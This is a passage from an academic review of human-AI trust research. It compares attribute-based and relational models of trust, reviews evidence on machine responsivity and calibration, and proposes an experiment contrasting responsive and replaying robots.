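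Jessica Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into a rating tool in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*. They planned a study in which 110 people would use a more or less responsive language model to find a terrorist threat in hundreds of news documents. In pilot data, the more responsive version scored higher on the tool. The AATS had already passed the same kind of test with its stories. The pilot does not show whether responsivity improves trust, calibration or performance.

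Better evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes. Bhat and colleagues' value-learning adviser could increase trust, and Salikutluk and colleagues' adaptive agent improved team results. Both findings support making machines responsive, but neither study tested Chiou and Lee's full account of how trust develops.

Long-term studies are scarce too, which matters more for a theory of repeated exchanges than for one of first impressions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 empirical studies in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* and found that researchers had paid little attention to how teams form or improve over time. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) adds that most studies of people working with AI measure only the person's trust, although teamwork also depends on how far the machine can trust the person. Johnson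 and Bradshaw's claim has had one fairly direct test of calibration, more than the AAT model has had, but the support for it is weak.

### How much of the rival view is already in AAT?

Wynne and Lyons had already included two of the main ideas in the relational models, task interdependence and a feedback loop. But their dimension is interdependence as the human perceives it, and that perception can be wrong. The firefighter may feel that she and the robot need each other when the robot could manage alone, or she may not notice that only she can finish the robot's search. Under Johnson and Bradshaw's approach, the designer would map the actual dependencies.

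The feedback loop is also narrower. Let *x* be what the machine does in an encounter and *y* what the person does. In the AAT loop, *x* and its results change how the person sees the machine next time. Chiou and Lee add a link in the other direction:

next *x* = *k*(*y*, situation).

In these models, the machine's behavior depends on the person's, so the designer has to choose both a set of features and a rule, *k*, for how the machine responds to the person. An AAT researcher could represent that rule as another characteristic of the agent, and the AAT model would still work. When Chiou and Jessica Lee turn responsivity into a list of criteria for rating a machine, they bring their relational account closer to an attribute model.

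*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) explicitly combines the approaches. It keeps the usual division of influences on trust into person, technology and environment, and adds team processes and phases of work through which trust changes. The framework is sensible, but adding more influences makes it harder to say what result would count against it.

An experiment could test whether responsiveness matters beyond the machine's actions. People in one group would each work with a robot that responds to them, while people in a second group would each work with a robot that replays its actions from someone else's session. Both groups would see the same actions and the same number of errors, but only the first could influence the robot. If neither trust nor calibration were better in the first group, that would count against the relational models. If either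 were better, the AAT model might still explain the result, because a robot that ignores its partner should score poorly on a synchronized mental model. Researchers would have to measure all six of the AAT model's perceptions and check whether they account for the difference.
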